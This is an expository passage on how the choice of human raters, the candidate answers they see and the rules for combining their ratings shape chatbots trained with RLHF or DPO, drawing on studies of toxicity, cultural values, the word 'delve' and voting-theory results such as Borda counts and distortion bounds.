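Whether the developer kept every rating or took a majority vote affected the models' toxicity more than twice as much as whether the raters were women or men. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while majority voting lowered it by 0.158.

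Part of the reason may be the amount of data. Raters agreed completely on only about 15% of replies, so requiring agreement discarded most of the dataset. But averaging leaves one rating per reply, as majority voting does, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating (−0.229). Majority voting therefore seems to lose something besides data, probably information about how divided the raters were.

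The choice of raters can make a noticeable difference to the trained model, though how much varies. On toxicity, the effect of training on everyone's ratings was about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings, which suggests that the two groups' ratings mostly changed the model in the same way. On emotional awareness, training on everyone's ratings improved the score by only 0.083, and the political and ethnic gaps were more than half that size. The choice of raters may matter most for qualities that people judge by less similar standards.

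### How much of a group's view the ratings contain

A model trained on "conservative ratings" has not necessarily learned a view that conservatives share. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's α, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 if everyone gives each reply the same rating and 0 if the ratings are no more alike than randomly shuffled ones. For toxicity, α ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and it was 0.38 for both women and men. Members of the same group therefore disagreed with one another 56% to 67% as much as they would have by chance. Women's average ratings differed from men's, but knowing a rater's sex would not help a developer much in predicting that person's rating of a particular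 reply.

These groups were collections of individuals from Prolific, an online panel, rather than organised communities. The participants shared no institutions and did not discuss the replies with one another. The "conservative" group combined Americans and Germans, whose conservatism may differ. A congregation that met to discuss what a chatbot should say to mourners might agree more closely and reach conclusions that none of its members would have reached alone.

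There was also little data. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. In the experiments by Christian and colleagues, differences inherited from pretraining persisted through tens of thousands of comparisons. The effect of a few hundred ratings may therefore understate how much a group could teach a model.

GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its own leanings may have affected the results. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against those of two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement, but the experts could have had the same leanings. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* that even when people split evenly between two courses of action, a model nearly always recommended the same one. If GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness is closer to that of White liberals, models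 trained on White liberals' ratings would score higher even if every group had taught its model equally well. Ali and colleagues call the higher scores "improvements", but a Black or conservative user might not agree.

### Leniency and values

In all three comparisons, the group that rated the original replies more generously ended up with the worse-scoring model. Men rated the replies as less toxic, and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic. Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the replies, and the models trained on their ratings showed less of it, at least according to GPT-4o-mini. These groups may have different values, or they may just rate more leniently.

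Suppose a strict panel rates three replies to the grieving user out of 5, giving a cold reply 2, a passable one 3 and a warm one 5. A lenient panel agrees on the order but adds two points to each mark, up to the maximum of 5, so its marks are 4, 5 and 5. DPO learns only which reply won, so the extra points would have no effect if the scale had no maximum. With the maximum, the warm and passable replies tie, and the lenient panel's ratings push the model less towards warmth. A panel with different values might prefer the cold reply because it finds restraint more respectful. Training on either the lenient panel's ratings or this panel's could produce a model that scores low on emotional awareness, even though the lenient panel prefers warmth.

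The ratings give some evidence that any leniency was limited to particular qualities. A group that was lenient about everything should have given kinder ratings on all five. Conservative participants did not differ significantly from liberal ones, or Black participants from White ones, on toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Men were milder about toxicity and stereotyping, but not significantly more generous on the other three qualities. These groups were also not just agreeing with every statement they saw, since they would then have agreed more often that replies were toxic.

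Careless or inconsistent rating is not a complete explanation either. Conservatives agreed with one another slightly less than liberals did, which could have made their ratings harder to learn from. But Black participants agreed with one another more than White participants did, and their models still scored lower. (Ali and colleagues reported agreement only for toxicity, so the pattern for emotional awareness could be different.)

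People from each group could compare the trained models blind to show whether the groups' ratings differed only in leniency or also in values. If the ratings differed only in leniency, both groups should prefer the model trained on the stricter ratings. If they differed in values, each group should tend to prefer the model trained on its own ratings. Ali and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's scores, which cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

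Kirk and colleagues warned in 2024 that slider scores are hard to compare between people, and they ranked models by which one each participant scored higher. Scoring every model generously therefore could not affect the rankings, so the regional differences in PRISM are probably not due to raters in some regions being more lenient.

Developers should not always remove leniency, though. Some people give high marks out of politeness or habit, and correcting for that would bring the data closer to what they think. Others give a crude joke a low toxicity mark because they believe adults should tolerate crude jokes, and a community might want its model to share that value. The level of the marks matters as well as their order when a developer decides where a model should start refusing requests.

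### The word "delve"

The best-known claim that raters changed a model concerns the word "delve", which many readers had begun to treat by 2024 as a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Willison (2024) summarised on his blog the journalist Alex Hern's theory that RLHF could have passed on the taste of raters hired in countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. If this were true, contractors hired to apply a company's standards would have also given the model some of their own vocabulary, which nobody had asked them to do.

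Part of the theory that models pick up Nigerian English from their raters is well supported: African workers do help train these models. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*, journalists describe interviews with workers in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa who train models like ChatGPT. But Nigerian English could also reach a model through pretraining. According to *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025), models learn from almost the entire internet, and regional usages in that text can spread.

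Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters might favour typical AI vocabulary. They took a small Llama model before and after the training that follows pretraining, and had each version continue thousands of scientific abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often, and it also made more use of many other words that researchers associate with AI writing. This suggests that pretraining alone does not explain the habit. Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, where one abstract in each pair contained more of the words that the later version used more often.

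The researchers recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, nine in ten of them from Africa, to choose between the versions. Excluding careless participants left 4,039 choices. The version with more of these words won 52.4% of the time. Training can amplify this small preference considerably. If a model were equally likely to write either version before training and β were 0.1, the ideal trained model would write the favoured version about 72% of the time.

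However, the experiment provides little evidence about whether Nigerian or African English was responsible. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing "delve" or other notorious AI words, because participants might have recognised them. They had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, where readers might have had the same preference. They also did not train a model on the participants' choices. They suggest that the raters' youth could explain the result, or that people skimming unfamiliar text take certain words as a sign of quality. Human ratings may not be the main cause of the change in Llama. Its later training also included example answers, and Meta reported that models had generated most of the data for that stage.

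In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) looked for the influence of Nigerian raters in finished models. The contracting firm Scale AI closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Chooi thinks Meta very likely used Scale AI, so Nigerians may have rated answers for the earlier model but not the later one. He measured how closely each model's pairs of neighbouring words matched samples of Nigerian and American English, before and after the later stages of training.

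Before those stages, the two models were about equally close to Nigerian English. Afterwards, Llama 2 had moved towards it and Llama 3.1 had moved away. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English tends to do. These results suggest that raters affect style, but Meta changed other parts of its training between the two models, and the Nigerian and American samples may contain different kinds of writing.

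The evidence on "delve" itself is weaker still. The word appeared about four times as often in the Nigerian sample as in the American one, but the Nigerian count was only five. After full training, Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian raters, used it more often than Llama 2 did (12 times in about 244,000 words, compared with seven in about 224,000). Chooi considers these numbers too small to support a conclusion, so for now the claim that African raters taught ChatGPT to say "delve" is a plausible guess.

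Chooi proposes isolating the effect of raters by training identical models on ratings from communities that speak different kinds of English. None of the recent studies that compare members of a community with outsiders does this for a chatbot. An older study cited by Aroyo and colleagues comes closer. In it, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from people in neither group, and that such differences could affect how well language models performed. A full test for a local community would train one copy of a chatbot on members' ratings and another on outsiders' ratings of the same answers, and then have both groups judge the results.

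## What answers the raters are given to choose from

Two groups with different values will still give similar ratings if the answers they see do not differ on the point where the groups disagree. Raters usually choose among answers that existing models have written, and a community cannot teach a model to prefer an answer the community never sees. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering only an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

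Suppose, as before, that a model gives a grieving user a religious reply one time in ten, and that the developer samples the two answers in each pair independently. If a congregation rates 10,000 pairs, about 1,800 will contain one religious and one secular reply, and about 8,100 will contain two secular replies. If the model gave a religious reply one time in a hundred, only about 200 pairs would be mixed. The other ratings would concern tone, length and wording. With few mixed pairs, the ratings hardly constrain how the reward model scores religious replies relative to secular ones, so the leanings it inherited have more influence. The standard dataset that Bhatia and colleagues examined had this weakness.

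### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning and wording, with 1 as the maximum. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

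These numbers make the answers look more uniform than they are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% exceed 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains. Neither study measured how varied people's own answers would be.

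When a community rates answers, how similar the answers are in values matters more than how similar they are in wording. For example, two replies to a mourner can share most of their words and differ only in whether they mention prayer.

### People and models in five countries

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the values in models' answers with those in the answers people prefer. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. On the first, people with *traditional* values emphasise religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while people with *secular-rational* values give these less weight and favour reason and individual autonomy. On the second, people with *survival* values put economic and physical security first, while people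 with *self-expression* values emphasise the environment, equality for women and gay people, openness to foreigners and a say in public decisions.

The researchers chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or for help in talking to one's mother. For each prompt, they had Llama 3.3 70B write answers that differed along a value dimension, then selected one answer from each end and a balanced one. The fourth option was the answer Llama gave without any instruction about values. About 70% of the prompts used the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the rest concerned gender roles or individualism. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite answer to each of 20 prompts. Professionals translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and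 Hindi, though half of the Indian participants read it in English.

A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's averages on the two dimensions gave their position on a map. In all five countries, the scores centred near the middle, but many people fell in each of the four corners. The countries looked so similar that, on everyday requests, these values varied more within countries than between them. A developer looking for traditional raters would therefore need to do more than choose a country.

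Then 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o judged whether each leaned to one side of the balanced answer. In English, nearly all the models favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores reached the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saved time in Hindi.

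The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer, so the 41% figure does not mean that 59% of people disliked what the models wrote. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, while random picking would give 25%. When the researchers included the default choices, people's scores shifted towards self-expression, although many still favoured survival values.

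Chance also contributes to the spread among people. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions combined, and a typical American had only five or six choices left after the default answers were removed. A model's score, by contrast, covered every prompt. The study is therefore better evidence that models neglect some values than it is of exactly how many people hold those values.

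### Why more randomness and more models do not help

Raters usually see at most four candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues report that in 60–80% of cases, four answers sampled from one model included no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one.

The researchers found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word, did not reliably widen the range of values in its answers. They had already set it to one, which is high for this purpose. Answers can differ in wording and still express the same attitude. When the researchers told GPT-4o "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four of its answers began with "Of course!" and asked in some form what was on the user's mind.

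A short calculation shows how hard it is to get variety from independent samples. If every answer has a 4% chance of being traditional, the chance that at least one of four is traditional is

1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%

which matches the average in the study. Raising this to 60% would take about 23 answers per prompt, too many for a rater to compare carefully. Taking each answer from a different model would not help either, if every model had about the same 4% chance. Mixing models adds variety only when their leanings differ.

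### Asking for different answers together

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a one-line prompt that asks a model to write four responses representing diverse values, with a marker before each so that software can separate them. Because the model writes all four in a single output, each new answer can differ from those before it.

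The instruction doesn't mention any particular values, but the average share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default. With the instruction, GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator ranged from a suggestion to try the task for five minutes to a reminder that life is about more than productivity.

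To test whether this helps training, the researchers took opening prompts from Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset. They compared independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o took the place of the raters and always chose the answer closest to one assigned value.

They then tried four ways of teaching two Llama models that preference. Prompt steering shows the model ten chosen answers as examples, without training it. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the chosen answers. The other two methods, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), both followed a round of fine-tuning. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

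The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the adapted Llama 3.3 70B more traditional than the original. A result of 50% means no change.

| Method | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
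| GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

With ordinary candidate answers, the model learned almost nothing about traditional values from DPO, even though the simulated rater was consistent. GRPO did somewhat better, perhaps because GPT-4o scored new answers throughout training, which let the model find traditional replies that were missing from the dataset. A small community could not keep rating new answers at that pace.

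The new candidates helped with all four values, including the two that models already favour. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, where the three training methods reached 55–70%. The new candidates did worse than the answers from 21 models in only one of the 32 combinations of value, method and model, which was using prompt steering to move the smaller Llama towards survival values.

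Some of GRPO's advantage with the new candidates may come from its settings. The researchers often used a larger β with the ordinary candidates, because some models otherwise refused or answered "no" to nearly everything. For traditional values, though, they used the same β for DPO with all three sets and still found a large difference.

Using an AI judge limits what the experiment can show about real communities. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' labels about 86% of the time on traditional versus secular-rational values and 78% on survival versus self-expression. Its errors matter less because the same judge chose the training answers and evaluated the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preference, whatever that is. But human raters also care about accuracy, warmth and length, and few want the most traditional answer every time, so their ratings would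 probably move a model less.

The researchers also chose the value categories. Their instructions to GPT-4o linked survival values to ethnocentrism and low tolerance, a description that a community concerned about wages and safety might reject. Zhang and colleagues accept that two broad dimensions cannot capture all human values. They consider their negative result stronger than their positive one. If ordinary candidate answers do not reveal even these familiar differences, they probably do not reveal finer ones either, but success on two dimensions does not show that the new method reveals everything a community cares about.

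### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used their method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Raters chose among four answers in conversations of two to four turns. On the first turn, three answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default answer. On later turns, all four came from negatively correlated sampling. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

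Raters were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. They explained 44% of their choices in writing, which can help distinguish a religious preference from a preference for a warmer tone. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions differ on a single question.

The dataset still represents some people better than others. Raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company checked their explanations in English. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

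One model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the candidates, so they differ only in the ways Llama varied them. Answers that vary in one respect may not vary in another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined how far answers in the dataset agree with users' claims, and found that the chosen and rejected answers agreed with the user to the same degree in 68% of the English comparisons. The dataset may therefore reveal little about whether some communities want a chatbot to contradict users more often than others do.

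In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) later trained models on Community Alignment ratings from India and Brazil, then compared the models' answers with each country's profile in an established study of cultural values. They found moderate gains for India and none for Brazil. One possible reason is that each country's ratings contain little that is specific to that country, since Zhang and colleagues had found little difference between countries on everyday prompts.

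Agarwal and colleagues instead built contrasting answers from survey responses. For each of 2,000 survey participants in 20 countries, AI models turned the person's recorded views into everyday dilemmas, each with one answer that fitted those views and one that did not. Training on this data brought a Llama model's answers 16–28% closer to the profiles of the five countries they tested. In blind comparisons, people in India chose this model 62% of the time as more typical of Indian values than one trained on Community Alignment. In Brazil the figure was 52%, about even. The method guarantees a contrast in values, but the survey participants never saw the answers that an AI model attributed to them.

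### Where cultural content is lost

Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about a wide range of values but do not express them by default. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, doubt that prompting can always bring out what a community needs, because much of the later training data contains little about culture. They used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets, defining cultural content broadly to include customs, preferences, biases, food, holidays and translation tasks.

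| Dataset | Use | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Fine-tuning on example answers | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Training on preferences | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | Under 1% |
| Aya Dataset | Fine-tuning on example answers | 68% |

The share of items with cultural content drops most straight after pretraining, mainly because the subject matter changes. About 42% of the labelled items from Dolci Instruct are mathematics, and only 3% of those have cultural content. The overall share is higher in the preference dataset than in the fine-tuning one, although Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline through the stages. The Aya Dataset is an exception to the decline because a large multilingual community wrote its prompts.

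These shares are rough, because human labellers often disagreed about what counted as cultural and the model's agreement with them was also modest. In the later datasets, the researchers labelled only the prompts, so they did not measure whether the answers were culturally sound. Pretraining data also covers places unevenly. Only one African location was among the 50 that appeared most often in CulturaX's cultural content.

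Sahu and colleagues also tried to make better use of the cultural content that remained. Fine-tuning a small model only on the cultural items barely changed its scores on cultural tests and made it worse at mathematics. Keeping all the data and labelling it by culture, place and subject worked better. Accuracy rose by eight percentage points on a test of social norms but fell by one on a test of everyday cultural knowledge. This suggests that labels can help a model use what it has learned but cannot supply missing knowledge.

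The two views are compatible because a model can express a broad range of values and still lack local knowledge. A model that has read much of the web can write a religious condolence when asked for varied answers, but it may not know which words people in a particular town use at a funeral. Four "diverse" candidate answers could all sound foreign there.

### Letting members write prompts and answers

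Community members can write the prompts, so that the ratings concern situations that matter locally. They can also write answers that no model would have generated.

*Aya* shows that community prompts can be rich in cultural content, and *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech dataset, shows one way to organise the work. Teams for each language wrote at least 2,000 prompts in their first language rather than translating them from English, and reviewed one another's work before a team leader approved it. The prompts were meant to get people talking, but a developer could collect questions for a chatbot in the same way.

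Zhang and colleagues tried open-ended answers before their main survey. About 200 people in each of the five countries judged prepared answers to ten prompts and could describe an alternative if none suited them. They also wrote their own ideal answers to four more prompts, on a platform where participants can vote on each other's contributions. The researchers used this exercise to choose the value dimensions for the larger survey. A developer could go further by including members' answers among the candidates, alongside a model's, and having other members rate both without knowing who wrote which.

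Writing answers takes longer than choosing between them, and it favours confident writers. A few contributors could end up defining the community's voice, although other members' ratings would provide some check. If the model would almost never produce the answers that members write, the developer may also need to fine-tune it on those answers first, so that it can produce similar ones during reinforcement learning.

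The developer would also have to make sure that people, rather than language models, wrote the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human responses online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use them as a baseline. If community members submitted chatbot text, the models' usual answers would again be among the candidates, but attributed to the members.

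## How conflicting ratings are combined into one score

Even when community members write the prompts and candidate answers themselves, they will not all prefer the same answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% wanted equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. A developer that recruits only Malaysians still has to combine conflicting ratings, and its method affects which Malaysians the model ends up agreeing with.

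The effect can be large. Say that 60% of the raters in the grieving user's town are devout and choose the religious reply over the secular one nine times out of ten, while the other 40% choose it one time in ten. If the developer pools all the ratings, the religious reply wins

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a gap of about 0.32 points. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model gives the religious reply about 96% of the time. If the devout raters are the 40% instead, the religious reply wins 42% of the comparisons and the model gives it about 4% of the time.

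Small changes in recruitment therefore have a large effect on the model's answers when a community is divided. If 50% of raters were devout, the model would give the religious reply half the time, and if 55% were, it would do so 83% of the time. A screening test could cause such a shift unintentionally.

The developer could raise β to 1, which would lower the share of religious replies to 58%. But β applies to everything the model learns from the ratings, so the model would also learn less about accuracy and warmth, on which the town may agree.

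### What pooled ratings measure

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per answer can explain everybody's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what it estimates when this is false. *Hidden context* is their term for anything that affects a rating but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions she had. They proved that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a term taken from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives.

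Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the scores rank answers by their actual average win rate against the alternatives. Training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average.

With two replies, the Borda count favours the one that wins more comparisons, but with three it can favour a reply that loses to another head to head. Suppose the town's options also include a blended reply that offers comfort and mentions faith only as a possibility. The devout 60% rank the replies religious, blended, secular, and the other 40% rank them blended, secular, religious. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume everyone chooses consistently.

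| Reply | Against religious | Against blended | Against secular | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blended | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Secular | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The religious reply beats each of the others head-to-head, which makes it a Condorcet winner, but the blended reply gets the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from Borda voting. It is debatable whether this is a failure here, since 40% of people rank the religious reply last and nobody ranks the blended reply last. Halpern and colleagues report a more common complaint, that the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

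The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the model writes four near-identical versions of the blended reply, each version is compared mostly with the other three and wins half of those comparisons. Its Borda count falls to 58%, and the religious reply, still at 60%, takes the lead although no rater's preferences have changed. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so this is a practical problem. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone must first decide which answers count as similar.

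Raters can exploit the Borda count too. If the devout 60% falsely reported that they preferred the secular reply to the blended one, the blended reply's count would drop to 40% and the religious reply would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this incentive to misreport. A congregation or political group that had agreed to rate answers together could coordinate this more easily than anonymous contractors who never meet, particularly if its members knew how the developer would use the ratings.

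These results describe an idealised reward model that can score each answer independently. A real one scores all answers with a single set of parameters, so fitting one comparison affects its scores for other answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that the trained model can therefore rank answer B above answer A even when every rater prefers A, because the parameters that would correct this pair fit other comparisons worse. This breaks even the weakest requirement of a voting rule. This is a proof that such cases exist, without an estimate of how often they occur.

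### How much benefit pooling can lose

A comparison shows which reply a rater preferred but not how much the choice mattered to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly, but some low-income students miss the information that would have made college affordable.

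If disagreement about every answer follows the same random pattern, RLHF still ranks answers by average benefit. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They note that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not conclude that the people with the strongest feelings should always prevail.

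Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and define

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility under the trained model

A method's distortion measures how far the average benefit people get can fall below the best achievable average, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people get half the benefit they could have had. The best achievable average is limited to models that stay as close to the original model as the trained model must.

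The calculation assumes that each person chooses by her own Bradley–Terry formula, in which a number *k* multiplies the difference in utility. (Gölz and colleagues call this number β, but it is not the β that sets the penalty on moving away from the original model.) A larger *k* makes choices more consistent. When *k* is 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time, and someone who values them only 0.1 apart picks the one she values more 62% of the time.

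Suppose 20% of a town values a religious reply at 1 and a secular one at 0, while the other 80% values the secular reply at 0.1 and the religious one at 0. The religious reply wins almost every comparison among the 20% and 38% of comparisons among the rest, which comes to 50% overall. The two replies therefore look equally good in the ratings, even though the religious reply's average utility is 0.20, about two and a half times the secular reply's 0.08.

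With many secular replies of this kind and only one religious reply, every pair would split evenly, and no method could pick out the religious reply except by luck. Gölz and colleagues used a case like this to prove that any method that sees one comparison per person has a distortion of at least

(k / 2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

which is about 2.5 at a *k* of 5. RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion at a *k* of 5 is at most about 6.4. With the penalty it can grow exponentially as *k* rises. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

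The exponential loss arises when raters mostly see answers that the trained model will rarely write. Suppose a local priest writes a reply that 97% of the town values at 1 and the rest at 0, and the developer includes it in nearly every comparison. The model almost never produces anything like it, so in practice the choice is between two other replies. The 97% value a plain reply at 0.2 and an unusual one at 0, while the other 3% value the plain reply at 0 and the unusual one at 1. At a *k* of 5, the unusual reply beats the priest's 3.6% of the time and the plain one beats it 3.2% of the time, so the unusual reply gets the higher score. In a direct comparison, raters would have picked the plain reply 71% of the time, and its average value is more than six times as high. Community-written answers could create this problem if the developer does not also train the model to write them. Gölz and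 colleagues do not settle how badly RLHF can do when the original model writes the candidate answers.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches the minimum distortion in all these settings. The developer trains the model until no other permitted model would write answers that raters prefer more often than not. This method does not score individual answers. When every answer loses to some other answer by majority preference, the model learns to give a mixture of answers. But when one answer beats all the others, Nash learning without a penalty settles on that answer alone. In the town with three replies, it would always give the religious one, which 40% of people like least. Its guarantee for average utility is the best possible, but it does not cover any particular group.

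In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let a model give different groups different answers. If half the users value only one reply and half value only the other, any single policy achieves an average utility of 0.5, while a model given each user's group can achieve 1. On people's ratings of four coffees, their method reduced the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08. The method requires each user's group memberships, which a developer may lack or have good reasons not to collect.

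A cheaper improvement is to ask each rater more than one question and record which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. A developer can then choose what to maximise instead of accepting whatever the formula favours.

### Majority votes, protected groups and juries

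Developers can combine ratings in other ways before or during training. The table applies four rules to the original town with two replies, again with an even starting point and a β of 0.1. Each figure is the share of the ideal trained model's replies that would be religious.

| Rule | 60% of raters devout | 40% of raters devout |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 96% | 4% |
| Majority vote of three raters per comparison | 99% | 1% |
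| Protect the worst-off group | 50% | 50% |
| Jury with half its seats for each group | 50% | 50% |

**Majority vote.** According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers reduce several raters' choices to the majority's choice before training the reward model. This makes sense when raters disagree because some have made mistakes. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But when raters disagree because their values differ, taking the majority exaggerates the difference. In the town, it turns a 58% preference into 62% of the training labels, and larger panels would exaggerate it further. It also changes the voting rule, because with enough raters per comparison, the reward model ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Among the three replies, the religious one would now beat the blended one.

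*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined majority labels in a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. The results suggest that training a model on these labels makes it overconfident about the posts people disagree on most. The same may happen in reward models, but this is still a hypothesis. A two-to-one split may also mean only that one rater misread the post.

**Keeping every rating** preserves the size of the minority in the training data, and Ali and colleagues found that it can also make training more effective than majority voting does. However, it keeps careless ratings too. The larger problem is that the model's behaviour does not preserve the minority even when the data does, as the 96% in the table shows. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Bradley–Terry reward model can express disagreement only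 by narrowing the gap between two scores.

A reward model can instead predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, to test how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a harmless one. A standard reward model did so 25% of the time. One that predicted a range, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. For the grieving user, this method would favour a reply that nobody strongly dislikes. The community would get blander replies, because any reply that deeply pleases one group and annoys another has a wide range.

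Fang and colleagues add that comparisons alone cannot determine the size of these ranges, since doubling every score and every range leaves the predicted choices unchanged. They solve this by also using labels that place individual answers above or below two quality thresholds. In their experiments, other reward models and AI judges supplied these labels. A community using this method would need to supply the labels itself to avoid reintroducing an outside model's standards.

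**Protecting the worst-off group.** *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows how poorly a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences. GPT-4 acted as the raters, following instructions that gave two groups different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second's 70%. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the second fell to 49%. At ten to one, it was 42%, which is worse than chance.

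One remedy starts by sorting raters into groups without using demographic information. The developer begins with two reward models, assigns each rater to the one that better predicts her choices, retrains each model on its own raters' choices, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly checks which group the language model serves worse and trains it to raise the score from that group's reward model.

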